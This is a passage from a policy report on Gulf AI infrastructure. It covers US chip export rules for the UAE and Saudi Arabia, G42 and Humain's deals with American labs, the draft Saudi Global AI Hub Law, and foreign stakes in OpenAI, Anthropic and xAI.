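| China | A commitment to prevent diversion and misuse of American technology | An agreement to cut AI ties with China |
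| G42's access | Licence-free until 6 April 2027 | Earlier licences divided officials because G42 might serve Chinese customers |

The US granted licences slowly at first. In September 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Microsoft to ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or about 19,000 H100s, to the UAE. In October the press reported licences for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, none of them for G42. That month Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) noted that construction was advancing while the US had yet to define its export rules.

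G42 received its own authorisation in November 2025, for up to 35,000 GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of what the first two Stargate buildings need, so the licences that the US government has announced would not have filled them even if G42 had sent every chip there.

### What the matching rule would cost

In May 2025 the White House committed the UAE to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres that match its own in size and power, rather than in dollars. Stargate UAE would cost $37.9 billion for 1 GW on Epoch AI's figures. If a gigawatt cost $45 billion in the United States, matching Stargate UAE's size would take $45 billion, while spending the same $37.9 billion would build only about 0.84 GW.

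A bigger uncertainty is whether the UAE must match spending on all its data centres or only on G42's. Epoch AI's figure of $7.6 billion for the first two buildings works out at about $76,000 per chip, including the building and power supply. At that price, installing 500,000 chips a year would cost $38 billion. The UAE would have to support another $38 billion of building in the United States each year if every data centre counts, or $7.6 billion if only G42's reported fifth of the chips does.

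The matching money would also buy the UAE shares in American data centres, on which it would expect a return. Its real cost is therefore the difference between that return and what it could earn elsewhere. Some of the spending might have happened without the rule. MGX joined the first backers of Stargate's American sites in January 2025, four months before the framework. If investments like that one count, the rule requires less new spending than it appears to.

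The US government announced in July 2026 that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions "matching investments" but gives no ratio, deadline or running total, so outsiders cannot tell whether the UAE is keeping pace.

### From licences to a list of approved companies

The war with Iran damaged data centres in the Gulf, but it also improved the UAE's standing in Washington. On 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department loosened its export rules for the UAE, citing the country's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign against Iran. The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle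 and xAI) receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or a place on the list, and a shipment qualifies only if all its end users have approval. State-owned companies do not count as government agencies, so ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi oil company, cannot use the government's exemption. MGX is not on the list either, though the Commerce Department intends to look favourably on its licence applications.

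The approval for G42 and Core42 is less secure than that of the American companies. It expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department acts first. To stay on the list, they must become American companies by then or apply again, but the rule does not define what becoming an American company involves. If G42 moved its legal home to the United States, American courts and regulators would gain direct authority over the company at the centre of the UAE's AI plans.

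The Secretary of Commerce decides each application within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which take part in ordinary licence reviews, have no stated role. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a former Commerce official said the new system would end debate within the administration over licences for companies like G42.

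The UAE is the only member of its new export category that does not belong to the multilateral export-control groups. The United States keeps an export control officer in the country and can still enforce its restrictions on who uses the chips and for what. But shipments that need no licence carry no licence conditions, so US officials have given up some control over each shipment and now depend more on checks after delivery and on the threat of removing a company from the list.

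Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the change corrupt. She pointed out that MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a crypto company linked to the Trump family, for a $2 billion investment, and said that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty. CNBC's report, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), found no evidence in the rule that these dealings had influenced it. The military and commercial reasons the department gave could explain the decision on their own, but they do not rule out other motives.

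### The November rule on Chinese customers

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting one in a foreign data centre. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. A rule that took effect on 19 November extends the controls to remote use.

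The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Operators must investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

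*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This US measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, using whichever bit length gives the highest score. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. A GB300 chip scores about 60,000 because it is especially fast at 4-bit operations, so about 200 would reach it. Fewer than three of the 1,400 servers in Stargate UAE's first two buildings would hold that many GB300 chips.

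The limit also applies to linked data centres as a group. If G42 spreads its campus across the country and runs the sites as one network, it cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's compute between them. Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

G42's place on the July list probably doesn't exempt it from the remote-access rule, because approval under that list leaves the general restrictions on end uses in force, and the rule is one of them. The same rule introduced a new licence requirement on chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not for the UAE. However, the Commerce Department threatens to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, so the UAE could lose the privileged status it now has.

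The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions. The rule may have little effect on Stargate UAE, since its main tenant is an American lab. It matters more for the rest of G42's cloud business, which might otherwise have sold spare capacity to Chinese firms.

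### What OpenAI signed on 2 November 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November that involve the company more deeply in the Emirati state than the data centre alone would. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a government project that turns regulations into a form AI models can read, so that the models can help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the rules.

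Abu Dhabi's food safety authority is already using the system for food imports, and the models run on chips inside the UAE. Officials can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision, so they can overrule the model if it wrongly flags a shipment. How often they do so will depend on whether they have the time and confidence to check.

Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, has also agreed to use OpenAI's models to analyse investments and assess risk. OpenAI signed a five-year deal with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to bring its models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. That contract runs until late 2031, but G42's right to receive chips without a licence ends in April 2027. Chips already delivered could keep working after that date, but adding more would depend on US approval.

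Under the fourth agreement, the oil company ADNOC will use Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*). ADNOC will first use it to plan the development of oil and gas fields, and expects it to produce a complete plan in hours instead of the months it takes now. Later, the companies want agents to connect production, refining, sales and trading, and to analyse demand, prices and margins before the oil is extracted.

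ADNOC's human experts will still oversee major decisions. The deal also includes cybersecurity work and staff training. The companies have not disclosed its price or start date. The system will run on G42's computing capacity, which helps ADNOC, a state-owned company with no automatic right to import the chips itself.

These arrangements create sovereign AI only in the sense that the data and the computing stay in the UAE. OpenAI still owns the models. If it withdrew them, by choice or on the US government's orders, the food inspectors could return to checking applications by hand. ADNOC would find it harder to do without the models if it had already rebuilt its planning around the agents.

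### What binds an AI company in the UAE

The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, before almost any other country, but it appears to have no framework law on AI as of December 2026. Its national AI strategy, which runs to 2031, includes strong governance and effective regulation among its eight objectives but gives companies no duties. A 2024 charter lists 12 principles for developing and using AI, including safety, privacy, transparency and human oversight, but sets no penalties for companies that ignore them.

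Abu Dhabi also has an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, created by law in January 2024 to shape policy, investment and research. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, chairs it, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was a founding member. The council launched MGX in March 2024. With these members, the council can make G42 do almost anything, but they have a financial interest in OpenAI's success and little reason to regulate OpenAI strictly.

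The federal data protection law, in force since January 2022, is binding. It gives people rights over their personal data, including a right to object to some automated decisions, and requires an assessment before certain risky processing. But companies had no deadline to comply until the government issued detailed regulations, which it had still not done by 2025. The law also exempts government data and government bodies that process personal data, so Abu Dhabi's permit checks would fall outside it.

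The UAE's financial free zones have their own data laws. The closest to an AI rule is in the Dubai International Financial Centre, which since 2023 has required companies that process personal data with autonomous systems to tell people about it, and to meet extra requirements when the processing is high-risk. The rule applies to firms in that business district, and Stargate UAE is in Abu Dhabi.

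The UAE could write stricter terms. In February 2026 G42 was the foreign partner in a similar deal, when it agreed with the American chip company Cerebras and an Abu Dhabi university to set up a national AI supercomputer in India. Joshi notes that Emirati money will pay for it, but that India's rules will govern it and require the data to stay in the country. The legal conditions made public for Stargate UAE, by contrast, come mostly from the US government, whose country supplies the chips.

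There is no sign that OpenAI or its partners persuaded the UAE not to pass a safety law, and no strict draft seems to have existed before the 2025 negotiations. The UAE publishes few records of how it makes policy, so this lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be in Korea. Still, the simplest explanation is that the government never wanted binding rules on a business it was building itself.

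### Whose risks the written terms address

The published terms of the chip deal serve American national security. Before adding a company to the approved list, Commerce officials assess its compliance record and American foreign policy interests. They do not have to assess whether models run on the chips could help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid. In May 2025 the Commerce Department promised that a joint working group would ensure strong security standards and, more vaguely, responsible deployment of AI infrastructure. No model-testing requirement has appeared in the published rules since.

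The terms do not address theft of the models either. To run its models in the UAE, OpenAI presumably has to store their weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) there. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without OpenAI's safeguards. The Biden administration introduced an export control on the weights of some advanced models in January 2025 but never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it, as Morrison Foerster notes. OpenAI has its own reasons to guard its weights, so the gap in the rules does not mean the site is insecure.

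Some of the security work could help with safety. To comply with the November rule, an operator must know who its large customers are, and a regulator trying to find out who is training powerful models would want the same records. But the rule concerns customers linked to China and a few other countries, and the operator keeps the records to satisfy American officials.

The UAE has no safety provision for frontier models, so it fails at the first of the four checks. The American chip rules do not count as safety provisions because they are security conditions. They would otherwise do well on all four checks, because they are in force, cover chips already in use, and allow Washington to demand information and cut off supply.

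Sanctions would be the strongest part of a future Emirati safety law, because the state could put pressure on OpenAI through G42, the electricity supply and state contracts. The government would have the most difficulty getting information. G42 can measure how much power the buildings use and, if it owns the chips, will know how many are working. But the government would have to ask OpenAI which model it trained on them and what its safety tests found, and OpenAI currently has no legal duty to answer.

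## Saudi Arabia: Humain, its US partners and the draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia wants AI data centres on the same scale as the UAE's, but it has built less and has a weaker position under US export rules. It is pursuing this goal mainly through Humain, an AI company that the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched in May 2025. A month earlier, the Saudi telecoms regulator had published the draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign law govern some data stored in the kingdom. The regulator hoped the law would reassure the foreign customers Humain needs.

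### What Humain does

Humain rents out computing power, builds AI models and sells software that runs on them. Its language model, ALLaM, specialises in Arabic and began as a project of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which also enforces the country's data protection law. Its other products include a chatbot, Humain Chat, and Humain ONE, a platform on which companies and ministries can run AI agents. HUMAIN (2025) announced that it would train the chatbot with Nemotron, Nvidia's openly published family of models and tools. The kingdom could therefore keep its Arabic models running if an American lab withdrew, but it would still need American chips.

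In 2026 the oil company Saudi Aramco acquired 49% of Humain, and PIF kept 51%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

Humain's targets vary. Fortune (2025) reports that it wants to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) describes a September plan for 1.9 gigawatts (GW) by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034, but by November Arab News was reporting a target of 3 GW by 2030. The 3 GW figure may be a new goal or a broader way of counting. Either 2030 target would be ambitious, since all the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026.

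### The American deals

Humain signed most of its large agreements around President Trump's visit to Riyadh in May 2025 and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington that November.

The biggest agreement with a frontier lab, for a 500-megawatt xAI data center in Saudi Arabia, came from the Washington visit. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that Elon Musk announced the site at an investment forum there. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* describes the deal as a framework agreement, which normally leaves the binding terms to later contracts. The deal also covers the use of xAI's Grok models across the country. Humain was also an investor in xAI, and its stake became SpaceX shares after SpaceX bought the lab in February 2026, so Humain stands to gain from the lab's success as well as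 from its rent.

Nvidia's plans for Saudi Arabia have grown faster than its deliveries. In May 2025 the company described up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 chips. Six months later the target was up to 600,000 chips within three years, some of them in the United States. In October, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported the next step. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), about 6,000 chips would start arriving by the end of 2026, and about 21,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips would follow in mid-2027 if the companies reach final agreements. Together, these chips would be about 4.5% of the 600,000. An unnamed American customer would take 50 of the 84 megawatts.

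AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, has a $10 billion deal with Humain for 500 megawatts. AMD, Humain and Cisco also formed a joint venture, and EnterpriseAM reports that its first project is a 100-megawatt data centre for Luma AI, a startup that makes video models. Humain led a $900 million funding round in Luma, so it helped fund the joint venture's first customer. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, plans to do more of this through a venture fund of at least $10 billion, which will invest only in companies that use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or set up a workforce in the kingdom. Because Humain will have helped fund these customers, the rent they pay will be weak evidence that Saudi data centres can compete on price.

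Amazon and Humain plan an "AI Zone" in Riyadh with 150,000 Nvidia chips. Amazon is separately opening its own $5.3 billion cloud region, which it announced in 2024, before Humain existed. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, gives an opening date of December 2026 for the region, and *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) also reports that it should launch in 2026.

| Partner | What the parties have signed or announced | Progress by December 2026 |
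|---|---|---|
| xAI | Framework agreement for 500 megawatts | No public sign of construction |
| Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips; most of the latest 84 megawatts still needs final agreements | A cloud service on Nvidia chips is running; 6,000 more chips due to start arriving by the end of the year |
| AMD and Cisco | $10 billion deal and a joint venture | AMD systems are serving customers; no sign that Luma's site has opened |
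| Amazon | AI Zone with 150,000 chips, and a separate cloud region | The region is due to open this month; progress on the AI Zone is unclear |
| DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer | Campus of 1.5 GW at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | The first 100 megawatts are under construction and due in 2028 |

The systems in operation seem to be small. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the AMD chips went live in August but gives no capacity, and Middle East AI News calls the Nvidia cloud a "small operational slice" of the larger commitment. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported the start of construction at the Oxagon campus on 1 September. Seven weeks later, Humain announced that Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, would be the first customer at what is presumably the same site (Arab News' *Nebius becomes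 Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)).

### Whether tighter budgets have slowed Humain

A finance adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, quoted by Hancock, says PIF has told the companies it owns to rely less on state money. Humain has begun to seek other funding. It wants to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029, and Bloomberg reported that it hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund from Saudi and foreign investors. Arab News puts the contributions attached to the Aramco transaction at 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion).

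On 8 November 2026 Humain also signed two loans with the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million will pay for about 25 megawatts of chips, and up to $373 million will pay for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW. Building the grid first is sensible, because a substation takes years to build and remains useful for decades, while a chip loses much of its value within a few years. It also means that Humain can announce a gigawatt of financed infrastructure when it has loans for only about 25 megawatts of chips.

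The funding so far is small relative to Humain's plans. Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE works out at about $38 million per megawatt, including chips. At that price, 25 megawatts would cost about $950 million, and the chip loan would cover less than a third of it. Building 1.9 GW would cost about $72 billion. Humain will not have to raise all of that, since tenants may buy their own chips. But the new money so far comes mostly from other parts of the Saudi state, which controls both Aramco and the infrastructure fund. PIF's restraint has therefore shifted costs within the government more than it has brought in outside money.

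Humain is late in opening its data centres. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* described two 100-megawatt sites, in Riyadh and Dammam. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Humain was still seeking bids to build a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, at an estimated cost of $1 billion. This may be a different site, but if Humain had already opened 200 megawatts, it would probably have said so.

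The tighter budget is only one possible reason for the delay. Humain had no announced American licence for its chips until November 2025, and the Iran war began three months later. The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the UAE also give foreign customers a reason to hesitate about any site in the Gulf. Humain told Bloomberg in September that it was still on schedule. No company has publicly cancelled a Humain project for lack of funds, so the budget has probably contributed to the delay without being its main cause.

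### The chip licence and its conditions

The US and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership during the crown prince's visit. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions the agreement but gives none of its terms. The statement also announced that Humain could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, the same limit as the UAE's G42. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) dates the statement to 19 November 2025.

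The approval depends on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department has not published. The department said that the Bureau of Industry and Security was discussing them with the companies and would monitor compliance, which suggests that some details were not settled when it announced the approval. The statement does not mention testing the models that run on the chips.

If they used as much power as the GB300 servers planned for Stargate UAE, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts. The AI Zone alone would need more than four times as many chips, and xAI's site would need about seven times as much power. Amazon, xAI or their suppliers could apply for their own licences, but the Commerce Department has not announced any for these projects. The 21,000 Vera Rubin chips that Humain wants in 2027 may also need further approval. Each is at least twice as fast as a GB300,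 so together they could exceed the 35,000-chip allowance.

Even this limited number of chips matters for safety. It equals about 88,000 H100s. A customer who rented all of them and ran them at 40% of top speed could train a model that reaches South Korea's threshold for high-performance AI, 10^26 operations, in 33 days.

Saudi Arabia also lacks the favourable export status that the United States gave the UAE in July 2026. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Fortune that Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. Humain's New York listing would help, because American regulators trust audited accounts more than a promise from a sovereign wealth fund. If Washington eventually asked for American ownership, however, Humain would have to give up some state control to get the chips its claim to sovereign AI depends on.

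The US rule of November 2026 that restricts Chinese companies' remote use of American chips also affects Humain. Nebius makes such use harder to detect because it rents computing to other companies, so Humain will probably need to know who Nebius's large customers are.

### The draft Global AI Hub Law, clause by clause

The Communications, Space and Technology Commission published the draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments for a month (CST, 2025). Despite its name, the draft is a law about data centres. O'Connell (2025), a lawyer in Saudi Arabia, points out in the commentary *KSA* that "AI" appears only in the title, while the text refers to "advanced technologies".

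The draft law builds on the idea of a data embassy, a data centre in one country that operates under another country's law. Reed Smith, a law firm, traces the idea to a 2017 agreement that let Estonia keep government data in Luxembourg. Saudi Arabia would offer something similar to companies as well as governments. A "hub" could be a whole data centre or a physically separate part of one. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) describe the three types of hub.

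| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A foreign government, called the guest country | A company under agreements with the guest country and Saudi Arabia | A Saudi-incorporated provider that the Saudi authorities approve |
| Whose data it holds | The guest country's | The company's own or its subscribers' | The provider's customers' |
| Whose law governs the data | The guest country's | The guest country's | That of the customer's home country, if Saudi Arabia has approved that country |
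| Agreement between governments | Required | Required | Not necessarily |

Articles 3 and 4 of the draft law cover private hubs, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025). The guest country would manage the hub and take full responsibility for it, while Saudi Arabia would protect the site and supply what it needs to operate. The hub's staff, premises, communications and data would have immunities similar to an embassy's. However, the hub could not be used to harm Saudi infrastructure or digital policy, and Saudi officials could enter in an emergency, such as a fire.

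Articles 5 and 6 apply most of the same terms to extended hubs, but a company runs the site and its government must guarantee that it follows the rules. CMS thinks the draft is unclear about how far a company's staff would share the immunities. Outside the hub, the company remains under Saudi law unless it obtains an exemption.

Articles 7 and 8 cover virtual hubs, the type most likely to matter to Humain because a local provider could run one for many customers at once. Courts in the customer's home country would have "exclusive jurisdiction" over the customer's content, including software, applications and data. They could order the provider to preserve or disclose it, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders. But Saudi Arabia could "take action" if it reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content might harm the kingdom or another state, or interfere in another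 state's internal affairs. The clause, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, does not list the actions officials could take.

Article 9 would let the Council of Ministers end any arrangement on national security grounds or if diplomatic relations with the foreign state break down. The protections for a private or extended hub would then continue for the period set in the agreement between the governments. Customers of a virtual hub would have 120 days to move their data, unless the government allowed longer. Under Article 10, an authority that the government has yet to choose would approve and monitor hubs. O'Connell adds that it would keep a register of them.

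### A German insurer's data in Riyadh

Suppose Saudi Arabia had enacted the draft law, approved Germany as a foreign state, and licensed Humain to run a virtual hub where a German insurer stored its claims records.

A German court investigating fraud could order Humain to produce the records, and Saudi officials would help enforce a final order. German data protection authorities could also demand information from the insurer, as they can today. Because only German courts would have jurisdiction over the content, a Saudi prosecutor who wanted the same records for an ordinary theft case in Jeddah would have to ask Germany, which could refuse.

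If Saudi security officials believed that the insurer's system was helping to attack the kingdom, they could use the clause that lets them "take action". The draft does not make clear whether this would allow them to copy the data or only to disconnect the servers. It also gives a German company no obvious independent body in Riyadh that could stop them before they acted.

American officials might have some access as well. Humain's chip licence requires reports, which probably cover who uses the chips but not the customer's files. If an American cloud company's Saudi subsidiary ran the hub, a US court could in some cases order the parent company to hand over data it controls abroad. The insurer would then have to consider German, Saudi and American law, even though the service it bought promised to apply only German law.

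If the insurer kept the keys in Germany, encryption would protect it better than the law would. Encryption works well for stored records but less well for AI, because a model normally has to process readable data. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory while processing it, and a cautious customer should ask for them.

The draft law does not currently help the insurer. The law firm CMS's regularly updated guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, said in 2026 that the government had not enacted the draft, and there is no sign that the Council of Ministers has approved it since. Data in Riyadh remains under Saudi jurisdiction, even if foreign law also applies to its owner.

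### The argument over giving up jurisdiction

The best argument for the law is that many foreign companies will not otherwise store sensitive data in Saudi Arabia, because their own countries may restrict transfers abroad and they may distrust Saudi courts. Morgan Lewis' *Practitioner Perspective* (2025) presents the model as an alternative to rules that force companies to keep data at home, which can be expensive. A German lawyer at Pinsent Masons expects it to make cooperation with EU countries easier, because EU law could apply in the hub without a complicated procedure. That seems optimistic, because whether the EU allows a data transfer depends partly on whether a foreign government can access the data in practice, and Saudi Arabia would still have the right to intervene.

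Some analysts also thought that embassy status would help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted American chips, because foreign operators would control the computers. Computer Weekly reported this argument in May 2025 but noted that Nvidia announced its first sale to the kingdom before the law existed. Humain has since obtained a licence, and Nebius and Luma have signed up as customers, without the law. The law may still attract governments and banks, which care more about jurisdiction than a video startup like Luma does. But the evidence so far is that chips, power and cheap capital matter more than the law.

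For a customer, the main objection is that Saudi Arabia could withdraw the protection when the customer needs it most. In a diplomatic dispute, for example, a foreign ministry would want its data kept safe, but the kingdom could end the agreement. Legal jurisdiction over the data also does not prevent covert access. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent by passing on users' private information. *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move*, a short commentary by the law firm Ashurst, also asks how practical data embassies are.

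The objection for Saudi Arabia is that it would host systems it could not regulate. If xAI rented a virtual hub from Humain and trained a model there, the model and its training records would probably count as customer content under American jurisdiction. If a Saudi ministry later worried that the model could help with cyberattacks, it could not demand test results in the ordinary way. To get them, it would have to argue that hosting the model might harm the kingdom and then intervene, which would be a drastic step.

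The kingdom would give up little today, because it has no rules on frontier models from which a hub would be exempt. The problem would come later, if it wanted such rules but had already exempted hubs in agreements with other governments. The law could prevent this with a short exception requiring every hub to report serious safety incidents and its total compute to the Saudi authority, without giving officials access to customers' data. None of the law firms' summaries mentions such a clause.

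### What else binds AI companies

Saudi Arabia had no general AI law in December 2026, and the CMS guide found no formal process to write one. SDAIA has published ethics principles and a guideline on generative AI that covers transparency, privacy, human oversight and risk management, but companies do not have to follow them.

The government has produced many more documents since March 2026, when it named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists a Responsible AI Policy, a draft AI-First Policy and draft guidelines on AI cybersecurity, among other documents. The National AI Risk Management Framework comes closest to a safety rule. *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (Elshaeri, 2026) describes it as a single method for agencies and companies to identify, assess, treat and monitor AI risks. Its launch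 announcement presents it as help for organisations and mentions no penalty. The government could make the framework binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts. This would affect Humain quickly because so much of the company's business is with the state.

The Personal Data Protection Law does bind companies. According to Crowell & Moring, it dates from September 2021, was amended in March 2023 and is enforced by SDAIA. It covers foreign companies that process the data of people in the kingdom, and SDAIA can fine them up to 5 million riyals ($1.3 million), or double that for repeated breaches. The 5 million riyal limit is over 60 times the maximum fine in South Korea's AI Basic Act. A company whose chatbot leaked patients' records could therefore be fined far more in Saudi Arabia than a developer that badly managed a frontier model would be in Korea. But the law protects personal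 data, so a model that explained how to attack a power station might not breach it.

### The four checks

Saudi Arabia has no safety provision for frontier models in force, so the other checks cannot be applied. The risk framework is voluntary and sets no penalties, but it would cover models on the market if it became compulsory.

There is no sign that the government ever drafted the missing rules, so their absence doesn't show that investors bargained them away. The draft hub law is better evidence of how the government weighs investment against regulation. In it, the government offered to limit its own jurisdiction to create "an attractive environment" for foreign governments and companies, so it is unlikely to start by imposing strict testing duties on the same customers.

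While Humain remains state-owned, the Saudi government would have less trouble getting information than Japan or Korea. It could ask Humain, which runs the data centres, for the reports on chips and customers that go to Washington. Those reports would show whether a tenant had used enough compute to train a very large model, but not what the model could do, and under the hub law the tenant could refuse to disclose that to anyone in Riyadh.

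## What a stake in a frontier lab buys a middle power

Humain invested in xAI, the lab it hopes to host in Saudi Arabia. Investors from the UAE, Japan and South Korea have also bought into labs that do business in their countries. These holdings could help oversight if an owner can learn or change things that a foreign regulator cannot, but they could also harm it, because a government that profits from a lab may be less willing to regulate it.

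### Who owns what

SoftBank has the largest stake. 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese report on SoftBank's November results, puts its total investment in OpenAI at $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company. SoftBank paid $30 billion of that in three equal instalments in April, July and October 2026. OpenAI's last funding round, in March, reached $122 billion on top of a $730 billion valuation, so 13% would be worth about $111 billion on paper.

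SoftBank raised the last $10 billion by selling bonds, which it must repay however OpenAI performs. The risk already worries its shareholders. SoftBank lost 1.1 trillion yen ($7 billion) in the three months to September (Kageyama, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, 2026). On 20 November its shares fell by as much as 16.6% in a wider sell-off of technology stocks (EconoTimes, *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI*, 2026).

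MGX has invested in three competing labs. Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) reports that it joined xAI's $20 billion round in January, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, and joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that it also bought shares in Anthropic's initial public offering in November. MGX told Bloomberg that its unrealised gain on Anthropic was about $20 billion at the end of the first day of trading. Its stake must be worth more than that gain, so MGX probably owns at least 1.1% of Anthropic.

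SK Telecom has a much smaller share, about 0.2% of Anthropic. Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO* that SK Telecom invested about $200 million from 2023 onwards and now holds about 38.6 million shares. They were worth $3.75 billion after the first day of trading, nearly 19 times what SK Telecom paid. Samsung and SK Hynix also invested in Anthropic in May, reportedly billions of dollars each.

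| Investor | Lab | Holding | Who controls the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | OpenAI | About 13% | Private shareholders, led by its founder, Masayoshi Son |
| MGX | Anthropic | Probably at least 1.1% | Abu Dhabi's ruling family and state companies |
| MGX | OpenAI | Co-led the $122 billion round | As above |
| MGX | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Joined the $20 billion round | As above |
| Humain | xAI, now part of SpaceX | SpaceX shares, received in exchange for its xAI stake | The Saudi state, through its wealth fund and Aramco |
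| SK Telecom | Anthropic | About 0.2% | SK Group, a private conglomerate |

### What the shares allow

A share normally gives its owner a claim on the company's value and a vote on directors and major decisions. Large investors in a private company often negotiate for more, such as a board seat or regular financial reports. They rarely get a direct say in how the company tests its products, because managers decide that under the board's supervision. An investor who wants to change a lab's safety policy therefore usually needs influence over its directors.

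Anthropic has made it very hard for an investor to gain control of its board by buying shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the IPO, describes a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the board. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) puts the number at four of seven directors. The existing trustees appoint new ones, so shareholders have no part in choosing them. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements are meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company.

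Shareholders elect the other three directors, but the seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of that vote. Holders of the public's Class A shares split the remaining 49.9%. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, all in Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but normally no vote. MGX's IPO shares are Class A, the only class on sale. The prospectus warns that Class A investors will usually be unable to change the result of a shareholder vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

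The founders could lose control, because their special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust would then run Anthropic, and that until then the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Foreign investors do not gain control in either case.

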